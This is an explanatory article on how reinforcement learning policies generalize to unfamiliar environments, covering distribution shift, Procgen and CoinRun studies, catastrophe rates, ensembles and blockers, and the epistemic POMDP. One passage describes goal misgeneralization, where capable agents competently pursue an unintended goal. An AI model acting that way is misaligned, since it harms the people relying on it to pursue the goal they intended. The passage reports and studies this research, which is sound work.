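# How reinforcement learning policies behave in unfamiliar environments, and how to train and test them for it

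## What makes an environment unfamiliar to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, counts Atari games, StarCraft II, car racing, controlling fusion plasmas and navigating stratospheric balloons among the method's successes. Biedenkapp also writes that the resulting agents typically do not transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in. Trial and error in the physical world is slow, and errors can be expensive, so much of the training happens in simulators. Deployment then usually puts the agent in an environment it did not train in.

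Developers might generate 200 simulated office buildings and train a delivery robot to carry a parcel from the entrance to a recipient, until it delivers nearly every parcel in all 200. They then send it into a building that was not among them. How the robot behaves there depends on how that building differs from the training buildings, and it can differ in several quite distinct ways.

### The decision problem

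The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the robot, a state records where it is, how fast it is moving and which doors are open, and an action is a command to the wheels. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

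A policy π(a|s) is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network. Training tries to maximize the policy's expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one delivery, say), usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function predicts the return before it arrives. The version that matters most below, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it obeys the Bellman equation,

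Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

with the maximum taken over the next action a′. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action available in whatever state comes next. That lets an algorithm learn from single steps, without waiting for the parcel to arrive.

Two algorithms appear throughout the literature. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q. It learns from randomly drawn samples of stored past steps by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO alternates between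 collecting experience and making several passes of updates that favour actions that did better than expected. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its old value in one round.

A plain DQN outputs one number per action, with no indication of how reliable that number is. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks separately on the same task and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks by default, all trained on the same data and differing only in their random starting weights and the order in which the data arrive.

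### Two hundred buildings as one problem

Each building is its own MDP. Researchers model them together as a contextual MDP, which adds a context, a variable drawn at the start of each episode and fixed until it ends. The context can determine everything about the resulting MDP except the list of available actions, including the layout, floor friction, lighting and reward. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another, and the aim is a high return on the test set without further learning.

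In Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade-style games, a number called a seed determines each level. The standard protocol, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, trains a policy for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels and then tests it on levels from the full range of seeds.

Whether the policy can observe the context makes a large difference. Biedenkapp gives a minimal case in which context and action are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only when they differ. A policy that cannot observe the context cannot choose well, however long it trains. The robot faces a milder version of this problem at a junction that looks identical in every building, when the lift is to the left in half of them and to the right in the rest. More training in the same 200 buildings won't help the robot choose the right way in a new one, but a sign on the wall, or the memory of a wrong turn a minute earlier, might.

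### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into the pieces that generate it:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

Here o is the observation, which for the robot is a camera image. From left to right, the factors are the starting state, the way a state produces an observation, the choice of action, the dynamics and the reward. A distribution shift requires a change in at least one of them.

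An environment is most obviously unfamiliar when its layout or starting state is new. For example, the corridors may run in other directions, or the robot may start in the basement. A change in dynamics is harder to spot. If the floor is polished stone where the simulator had carpet, the same braking command produces a longer stop. The observations can also change in an otherwise ordinary building, for instance because someone mounted the camera ten centimetres lower. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a change in observations that leaves the dynamics alone a "sensory anomaly", and a change in the dynamics a "semantic anomaly".

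A cue that always accompanied the reward in training can also stop doing so. Suppose that in all 200 buildings the recipient waited at the front desk. The policy was rewarded for reaching the recipient, but driving to the desk earned the same reward. In the new building the recipient is on the third floor. The reward rule hasn't changed, and under Wibowo and colleagues' accounting this is only a new starting state. It still deserves separate treatment, because training never favored going to the recipient over going to the desk.

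Their scheme also includes the policy's implementation, which is easy to forget. If engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, the same trained policy may choose different actions in the same building.

These distinctions matter in practice because a policy's tolerance of one change is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for six methods of training a simulated robot hand from camera images. Under the harder changes of colour, PIE-G lost about 30% of its training performance and SGQN lost about 64%. When the camera moved instead, PIE-G lost about 81% and SGQN about 43%. These percentages are approximate because the training scores were read from published curves. Wibowo and colleagues also cite a PPO policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, whose return fell from 5,751 to 901 under noisy observations and to 3,790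 when noise of the same nominal size disturbed its actions. Noise of the same nominal size may not be equally severe in both cases, but a developer who had tested only noisy actions would have badly underestimated the effect of noisy observations.

A shift can leave the observations looking normal. In another of their examples, an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera is accurate. Then the share of episodes that begin on the left drops to 30%, and at the same time the camera starts mirroring its picture. The camera therefore still shows the agent starting on the left in 70% of episodes. The change can be detected only once the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

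### New samples and new distributions

If building 201 comes from the same generator as the first 200, it is a new sample from the training distribution, and testing the policy on it resembles an ordinary held-out test in machine learning. If the generator only produces offices with stairs and building 201 is a hospital with ramps, the hospital is outside the training distribution, usually called "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

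A policy can fail in new environments even when they come from the same distribution as its training environments. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained DQN agents on small grid maps, each with one goal square and one square of lava, and tested them on new maps from the same distribution. Even after training on 1,000 maps, the agents sometimes moved onto the lava in new ones, although the rules, the dynamics and the meaning of the colours had not changed.

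The boundary between the two cases is also less sharp than the terms suggest, because a policy may never encounter a rare feature that its training distribution includes. Suppose the generator puts a ramp in only one building per thousand. A building with a ramp is then formally inside the training distribution, but the chance of seeing no ramps in 200 draws is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. For most robots trained this way, a ramp is as new as it would be if the generator never produced one.

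### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot cannot predict some things because they are random, and others because it lacks experience. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a car. If the car is accelerated repeatedly with the same force, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This randomness in the process itself is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, if all anyone knows about the car's mass is that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, weighing the car would reduce the uncertainty.

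Epistemic uncertainty is the kind of uncertainty that should indicate an unfamiliar environment. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) explicitly require an agent's epistemic uncertainty to be greater in environments very different from those it trained in. They note that this is in tension with the goal of generalizing. An agent that handles a new building well doesn't need to report high uncertainty there, so its uncertainty should be high where the policy fails to generalize rather than in every new environment.

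Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data from the same source does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, which qualifies the usual textbook account. To adapt the proof's construction to the robot, suppose the new building has automatic doors that are equally likely to open on approach or only for a badge, and no simulated building has such doors. The robot has one bit of uncertainty about the doors, which a million more simulated buildings would not reduce but a single attempt at a real door would remove. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples of the same kind would reduce and a part that only a different source of data would reduce. If a fraction η of the training data bears on the question, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η, so it becomes very large when η is small. A larger run of the old simulator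 may not help a developer facing an OOD building.

### Measuring the shortfall

The most common measure of how well a policy transfers is the generalization gap, its average return over the training contexts minus its average return over the test contexts. If the robot averages 0.99 in its 200 training buildings and 0.90 in unseen ones, the gap is 0.09. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random has a gap near zero because it does about equally badly everywhere. A test set that is easier than the training set also makes a policy seem to transfer better than it does. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside test performance.

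Regret compares the policy with a reference in the same environment. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected regret of policy π on level θ (a level is a context) as

regret(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected return and the maximum runs over all policies π′. This separates a bad policy from a hard building. If the lift is out of service half the time and no robot could average more than 0.50, then a return of 0.45 means a regret of only 0.05. In an easy building where 1.00 is possible, a return of 0.90 means twice that. One caution applies to new buildings in particular. The best policy for a given level already "has" the floor plan, in effect, whereas a robot on its first visit must look for the lift. Some regret is then unavoidable, and a fair judgement has to allow for it.

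### Three ways to fail

Both measures start from average return, and an average can conceal what a deployer most needs to find out. Let the robot earn +1 for a delivery, −1 for falling down a stairwell and 0 for anything else, with no discounting. Here are three imaginary robots, each making 100 deliveries in new buildings:

| Robot | Delivered | Ran out of time | Fell down the stairs | Left parcel at an empty desk | Average return |
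|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |

Robot A fails harmlessly. Robot B makes more deliveries but should not be used in a building with people on the stairs. Kenton and colleagues count a timeout on test maps as an acceptable failure and contact with lava as an unacceptable catastrophe, and they report the catastrophe rate separately from the success rate. Separate reporting was necessary in their second environment, a simplified version of the Procgen game CoinRun, because the agent lost 5 points for either a timeout or a fall into lava, so average reward could not distinguish the two. Which failures count as catastrophes is a judgement about the task, not a property of the algorithm, since a late parcel is a nuisance if it contains stationery but may be a catastrophe if it contains blood for an operating theatre.

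Robot C drives well and avoids the stairs but goes to the wrong place, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including CoinRun agents that ran skilfully past the coin they were supposed to collect. They argue that this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Robot C only leaves ten parcels in the wrong place, so competent pursuit of the wrong goal isn't always a catastrophe, but it does need a different fix from incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers policies that plan with a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. Improving that model would probably reduce incompetent failures, but it can make matters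 worse if the policy's notion of reward is wrong. For example, a better model of stone floors might keep robot B off the stairs, but it would also get robot C to the empty desk sooner.

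## Measuring how performance depends on familiarity

To measure how well the delivery robot performs in new buildings, a developer has to keep some buildings out of training. Holding back a few deliveries isn't enough, since a robot that has memorized 200 floor plans will also do well on new deliveries inside them. The developer also has to keep the test buildings out of tuning, because trying ten learning rates and keeping the one that scores best in those buildings is a small way of training on them.

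The developer then varies how familiar the test is. They can train separate policies from scratch on 25, 50, 100 and 200 buildings and test them all in the same held-out buildings. Or they can fix the training set and make the test buildings progressively less like it, for example by making the floors 10%, 20% and 30% more slippery. Each method gives a performance curve. The first curve helps the developer judge whether another hundred training buildings would be worth paying for, and the second shows how much slipperiness the robot can tolerate.

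Each point on the curve needs the shares of episodes that end in success, in a timeout and in a catastrophe. Suppose that going from 50 training buildings to 200 raises successful deliveries from 70 to 85 per hundred attempts, while timeouts drop from 25 to 10 and falls down the stairs stay at 5. A plot of successful deliveries alone would show only the improvement. Rare catastrophes also take many test episodes to find. If the robot falls on 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of showing no falls. The section on deployment explains how to turn such counts into bounds on the failure rate.

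### CoinRun and Procgen

In 2018 researchers still commonly trained and tested agents on the same game levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with a practically endless supply of generated levels, so that agents could be trained on some levels and tested on others. A character starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the level also ends after 1,000 steps.

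Each PPO agent trained for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, and was then scored on new levels. A second experiment used the same procedure with random mazes, in which the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it and has to remember where it has been. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
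|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent that had mastered 100 CoinRun levels failed on a third of new ones, even though the new levels came from the same generator. With 16,000 training levels, the agent did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. But an agent trained on 16,000 mazes still failed one new maze in eight, so a number of levels that is enough for one task may be far too few for another.

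Performance on new levels also depends on the network. The CoinRun figures above are for agents using a network called IMPALA-CNN. Agents with a smaller, older network did no worse after training on 100 levels, solving 66.8% of new levels, but they did worse after training on 16,000, solving 87.6%.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, released Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games including CoinRun. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and found that in almost every game the agents strongly overfit small sets of levels. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the training score, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually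 harder to fit. They argue that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, because skills learned on easy levels help the agent with hard ones.

One of their experiments imitated the older practice of training on a fixed game. The agent always began on the same first level and reached each later level only by completing the one before it. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers tested them on randomly drawn levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

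Running the full range of training sets takes a lot of compute, so for routine comparisons they recommended using one point on the curve, either 500 training levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one. Most later work uses those numbers, which makes methods comparable, but a developer who wants to know how much adding levels would help needs the whole curve.

### How the curve looks now

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, drew such a curve for Super Mario Bros. They trained PPO agents on 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All agents earned reward for progress and for finishing. The "killer" also earned a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" for gathering coins and power-ups. These are the percentages of new levels that each agent won:

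| Training levels | Runner (no bonus) | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Averaged over the whole range, each tenfold increase in training levels multiplied the odds of winning by 3.70 for the runner, 2.83 for the killer and 4.34 for the collector. A factor of 3.70 would raise an agent's win rate from 50% to 79%. But the runner had nearly stopped improving by 10,000 levels, and the killer got worse after that. Arimura and colleagues suggest this may be because every agent trained for the same total number of steps. With 50,000 levels, the killer visited each one a fifth as often as with 10,000, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them. Developers who add environments without adding training time could see the same effect.

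Their win rates can be much higher than an agent's chance of success on a single attempt, because they gave each agent ten attempts at a level and counted the level as won if any attempt succeeded. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt would win 97% of levels by that rule. The rule suits a study of what an agent is capable of, but not a test of reliability, since a delivery robot that fell down the stairs nine times before delivering the parcel would still pass.

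The upward trend also appears in robot control. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trains a single policy on robots with different bodies, varies the number of robots from 25 to 100, and reports better control of unseen robots as the number grows. On sloping ground, the paper's own method gained more from additional training robots than its baseline did.

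Developers can also improve generalization without adding training levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) ran Procgen with sharper images than the usual 64×64 pixels. The standard network flattens its final grid of image features into one long list, so one of its layers grows with the square of the resolution. They replaced that step with an average over the grid, which keeps the network the same size at any resolution. With each network at its best settings, the modified network scored 28% higher than the standard one. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, which suggests that some of what looks like poor generalization is difficulty detecting objects in the image. Changing the training objective can also help. LEEP, a method described in the next section, does this and improves results on several Procgen games.

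### Comparing the policy with random play

A small generalization gap proves little, since random play has one too. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that a large gap can be just as hard to interpret. In the Procgen game Heist, an agent has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. After 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, agents averaged 6.94 on those levels, where random play scored 3.54. On new levels they averaged 3.00, which Keshari couldn't distinguish from random play's 3.15. The gap of 3.94 alone would have suggested that the agents transferred part of their skill.

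Keshari also found that scores can depend heavily on how the evaluator turns the policy's probabilities into actions. The evaluator can sample each action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one ("greedy" selection). In the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones, while random play scored 1.17. This is plausibly because a greedy policy in an unfamiliar spot can repeat one useless move until time runs out, while a policy with some randomness eventually tries something else. Greedy selection did better in other games, such as FruitBot, so no general correction exists. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested on held-out levels. All eleven sampled actions for their policy-gradient agents (PPO and its relatives), but nine did so without explicitly choosing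 a method at the point of evaluation.

Evaluators should test one fixed version of the policy, select actions the same way on training and test levels, fix the random seeds that determine the levels, choose the statistical tests in advance, and report the score of random play on both sets of levels. These steps take little effort. For a robot, evaluators should also select actions exactly as the deployed robot will.

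### Counting catastrophes in small grids

None of these curves separates timeouts from deaths. Kenton and colleagues designed their experiments to make that distinction. They also used small training sets, because a developer can seldom show a robot every danger in advance.

Kenton and colleagues tested DQN agents on 5×5 grid maps with walls and lava. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava and 0 if fifty steps pass without either. It sees the whole map in one version, while in a harder version it sees a 3×3 window and uncovers the map as it moves. They trained agents on up to 1,000 maps until performance on those maps had converged, repeated each training run with nine random seeds, and counted outcomes on new maps. No agent solved all the new maps, and those that failed often touched the lava rather than running out of time. Agents that saw the whole map solved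 more new maps but touched the lava about as often.

They then tried several changes that required few extra resources. The first was an ensemble of nine DQNs with different starting weights. The agent averages the nine Q estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest average. In one example state, where a step to the left leads into lava, one of the networks would have taken that step on its own, but the average favoured a safe move. Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar maps.

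The second change was a blocker, a separate network that predicts whether an action will be catastrophic. During training, Kenton and colleagues stored every state and action along with whether a catastrophe followed, and they trained the blocker on those records. At test time, the agent proposes its best action. If the blocker's predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, the agent proposes its second-best action, and so on. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

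Both changes substantially reduced deaths on new maps, even with very few training maps. With more than 100 training maps, however, agents with a blocker solved fewer new maps than plain DQN did, probably because the blocker also rejected safe moves. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a death is than an unfinished task. The blocker also learns to recognize only the last action before a disaster, so it would not block a choice that makes death unavoidable ten steps later.

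### Why the same fixes barely helped in CoinRun

That weakness matters in CoinRun, where Kenton and colleagues ran their second set of experiments. They removed every obstacle except lava and cut training from 256 million steps to 10 million. They trained five PPO agents for each training-set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels), then combined the five either by majority vote over their chosen actions or by averaging the networks' outputs before drawing an action. Apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels, neither ensemble died less often or solved more new levels than a single agent did on average. Agents with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, did worse than agents without it.

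Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grids, the agent dies one step after a bad decision, so correcting that one action saves it. In CoinRun, the agent spends several steps in the air before landing in the lava and can't save itself during the jump, so the ensemble would have to detect a bad jump at take-off.

So they asked whether the ensemble could at least predict a death and call for human help. They combined the value estimates of the five PPO agents into one score,

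U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the mean of the estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The agent calls for help when the score crosses a threshold. For illustration, take α = −1 and β = 1, so that a higher score is more alarming. If all five agents estimate a value of 4, then μ = 4, σ = 0 and U = −4. If they estimate 4, 3, −4, 4 and −2, then μ = 1, σ ≈ 3.35 and U ≈ 2.35. The second state is more alarming both because the agents expect less from it and because they disagree about it.

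Lowering the threshold catches more deaths but also raises more false alarms. Researchers usually summarize this trade-off by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before a death scores as more alarming than a randomly chosen moment that isn't. In tests on 1,000 new levels, including σ clearly improved predictions of a death on the next step for agents trained on only 10 levels. The improvement was smaller for agents trained on more levels and for predictions of a death within ten steps.

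The one-step prediction is easier because the outcome is nearly settled. The character is already falling towards lava, and the current image contains most of the relevant information. Ten steps earlier, it may still be running along solid ground, and whether it survives depends on a jump it hasn't made yet. The value estimates at that point average over good and bad jumps, so they are similar to the estimates at any other safe spot.

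Unfortunately, the most accurate predictions are the least useful because they tend to come too late. A warning one step before the character hits the lava will often come when it is already in mid-air, and a human with the same controls couldn't save it either. Similarly, an alarm might sound only once the delivery robot's front wheels are over the top stair. Developers should therefore measure an alarm's accuracy at the latest moment when someone could still intervene.

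### Distance as something to turn up

The experiments so far vary how many environments the agent trains on. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, varied how far the test environment lies from the training environment, and they wanted that distance to be a number. They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games, small enough for a program to list every state and the probability of every transition. They then added random noise to those probabilities. If p(i→j) is the original probability that an action leads from state i to state j, the new probability is

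p′(i→j) = (N·p(i→j) + δ(i→j)) / (N + Σ δ(i→k)),

where N is the number of states, each δ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the sum runs over all states k. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a game might have three states, A, B and C. From A, the action "right" leads to B with probability 0.8, leaves the agent in A with probability 0.2 and never leads to C. If the draws for A, B and C are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the numerators are 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 for A, 3 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.2 for B and 3 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 for C, and the denominator is their sum, 3.2. The new probabilities are about 22%, 69% and 9%, so the agent can now move to C, which was impossible before. In Pac-Man, such a move looks like a ghost teleporting across the board.

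If the draw for C had been −0.3, the formula would have given C a probability of about −12%. A program has to correct negative probabilities, but the formula doesn't specify how, and the correction affects how severe the noise is. Bono and colleagues used draws with a spread of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. If those are standard deviations and the program sets negative entries to zero, then in a large game low noise sends about one move in 26 to an arbitrary state, and high noise sends about one in six.

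Increasing the spread moves the test steadily further from the original game, which a set of new Procgen levels can't do. The method is limited as a measure of distance because it needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for a real building, and it treats all changes the same. The spread is equal for a small chance of skidding at the top of a staircase and in an empty corridor, even though skidding matters far more on the staircase.

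### When training without noise wins

Bono and colleagues created 60 variants of the three games. On each variant, they compared an agent trained in the noisy target game with an agent trained in the original game and exposed to the noise only at test time. Nearly all the agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate estimate of Q for every state and action instead of using a neural network. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents.

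Surprisingly, in many of the variants, agents trained without noise earned more reward in the noisy game than agents that had practised in it. This happened at both noise levels and with two different learning algorithms. Bono and colleagues call this the indoor-training effect, after a tennis player who learns her strokes in a calm hall and then outplays someone who has only practised in the wind. They also found it with changes that are easier to interpret, such as a different movement rule for the computer's paddle in Pong, although the margin was smaller.

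The result may sound as if the wrong training environment can be better than the right one in principle, but it can't be. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the noisy game, and π* for the policy that maximizes it. By definition

J(π*) ≥ J(π)

for every π, including any policy that comes out of noise-free training. An agent that found π* could not lose. The agents that trained in noise lost because they hadn't found it after 1,000 episodes. Random jumps make the outcome of each action a poorer guide to its value, so an agent needs more experience to learn the same thing. The effect is about imperfect learning, which is the normal condition of any policy trained on a budget.

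The advantage of noise-free training doesn't always appear, and differences in what the agents explore may help explain why. For each game, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. This share was higher on average in games where the agent trained in noise won than in games where it lost. (They also report positive correlations between this share and the advantage of noise-free training, which would imply the opposite, but the sign conflicts with their own definition of that advantage, so the comparison of groups is safer evidence.) In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares the case where noise-free training does worse to a tennis player who learns only a forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside. Similarly, the delivery robot may learn its routes faster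 in a simulator without wheel slip, but if it only ever reaches the edge of a staircase by slipping, it will never have practised backing away from one.

This pattern across games doesn't establish that exploration causes the difference. The games are tiny, and the only check with neural networks used just Pac-Man, with 50 DQN agents per result. Bono and colleagues report average reward, so their results don't show whether the agents that trained without noise died less often or just played faster.

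### Noise in larger systems

Evidence from larger systems is partly consistent with this. Glossop and colleagues (2022) found that the same observation noise does much more damage during training than at test time. Starting from that finding, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural-network policies to move simulated bodies while adding noise to their observations. Mild noise badly impaired learning on the two hardest of the three tasks. Periodically resetting the networks' weights, which counters their tendency to overfit to early experience, helped more as the noise increased, which is consistent with the view that noise mainly interferes with learning.

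*ENVS* (2026) reports a similar, small result for language-model agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It compares agents on 300 tasks with disturbances added. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without disturbances completed 23.7% of the tasks, and one trained with disturbances completed 21.7%, a difference of six tasks. With the paper's own training method, which gathers its examples by search, the agent trained with disturbances did better, completing 29.0% compared with 28.3% for the one trained without them.

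In other experiments, noise during training helped. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels while replacing some of their actions with random ones. This improved scores on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried. An agent trained on few levels can memorize a sequence of moves, and random actions push it off that sequence into situations it would otherwise never see.

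*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool results did better in both noisy and clean tests. But when the researchers removed their controls on how they injected this noise, the agents did worse on all four reported measures than agents trained without noise.

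## Why a policy that is optimal in training can fail in a new setting

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that a reinforcement learning policy can be the best possible one in every training environment and still be a poor choice for new environments from the same distribution, because what is best for an agent that knows its environment can be bad for an agent that has to guess. This problem is separate from memorization of the training levels, which is one explanation for the failures in CoinRun and the mazes. If memorization were the only problem, the remedies would be the ones that work for image classifiers, such as more data and a better network.

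### The zookeeper and the map

"Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult" gives the example of a robot that feeds otters. It trains in several zoos and then has to find the otter enclosure in a new one. It can either look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live.

The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the training reward favours reading the map over looking through windows. But each new zoo has a new map. If the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, whereas it would have found them in 95% by looking through windows. With enough training zoos, it would read more than 95% of new maps correctly, and reading the map would be the better strategy. With fewer, the training reward still favours the map, because the robot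 never misreads a training map.

This task is fully observed by the usual definition, since the map contains everything the robot needs. But the robot doesn't know how to decode an unfamiliar map, so in practice the location of the otters is hidden from it. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the argument, explains that the agent can see the context but not how the environment will behave in that context.

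### Repeating the same wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task that is almost ordinary image classification. In each episode, the agent sees one picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again about the same picture, for up to 20 steps. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

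The state here is only the picture, which doesn't change after a wrong guess, so the DQN agent makes the same greedy choice every time. This does no harm on the training pictures, where that choice is right. But if the agent's first answer on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that answer until time runs out. Other algorithms can have the same problem. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so an algorithm that treats the training pictures as an MDP can perform optimally in training without learning to try a different answer after a wrong one.

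They compared this agent with two variants. One follows DQN for the first guess and then guesses at random. The other ranks the labels by a classifier's confidence and tries them in that order. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than DQN on new ones. If the first guess were wrong for 15% of new pictures, the DQN agent would lose an average of 3 points per picture (0.15 × 20). Guessing at random after a miss would lose about 1.3 points, and trying the other nine labels once each, even in random order, would lose 0.75.

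### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent's observations can leave out part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues define a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the environment.

The analysis starts from a prior P(M), the probability of each environment M before training. Here M fully describes how every context behaves, including contexts outside the training set. For the delivery robot, one M covers all buildings. Training supplies evidence D, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M|D), the probability of each environment given D. Many environments usually remain possible, because they behave the same way in the 200 training buildings and differently in the rest.

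An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of M from the posterior. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, without learning which M it is in. Formally, the state is the pair (M, s), the observation is s alone, and the dynamics and reward are

T((M′, s′) | (M, s), a) = T_M(s′|s, a) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise,

r((M, s), a) = r_M(s, a).

The expected return of a policy π in this problem is therefore its average return over the posterior,

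J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M|D).

A policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true environment is drawn from the prior P(M) and the training evidence D comes from that environment. The probability that M is the true environment given D is then exactly P(M|D), so both expected returns are the same average. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP, known as the Bayes-optimal policy, therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy.

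The mathematics of the epistemic POMDP comes from Bayesian reinforcement learning, which researchers had mostly used to help agents explore efficiently during training. Here the agent is tested on a single episode, so exploring helps only if it can use what it learns before the episode ends. The epistemic POMDP also resembles meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to do well across many tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains that the tasks in meta-learning actually exist, while the epistemic POMDP assumes one true environment and attributes the range of possible environments to the agent's ignorance.

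### Two labels and the square-root rule

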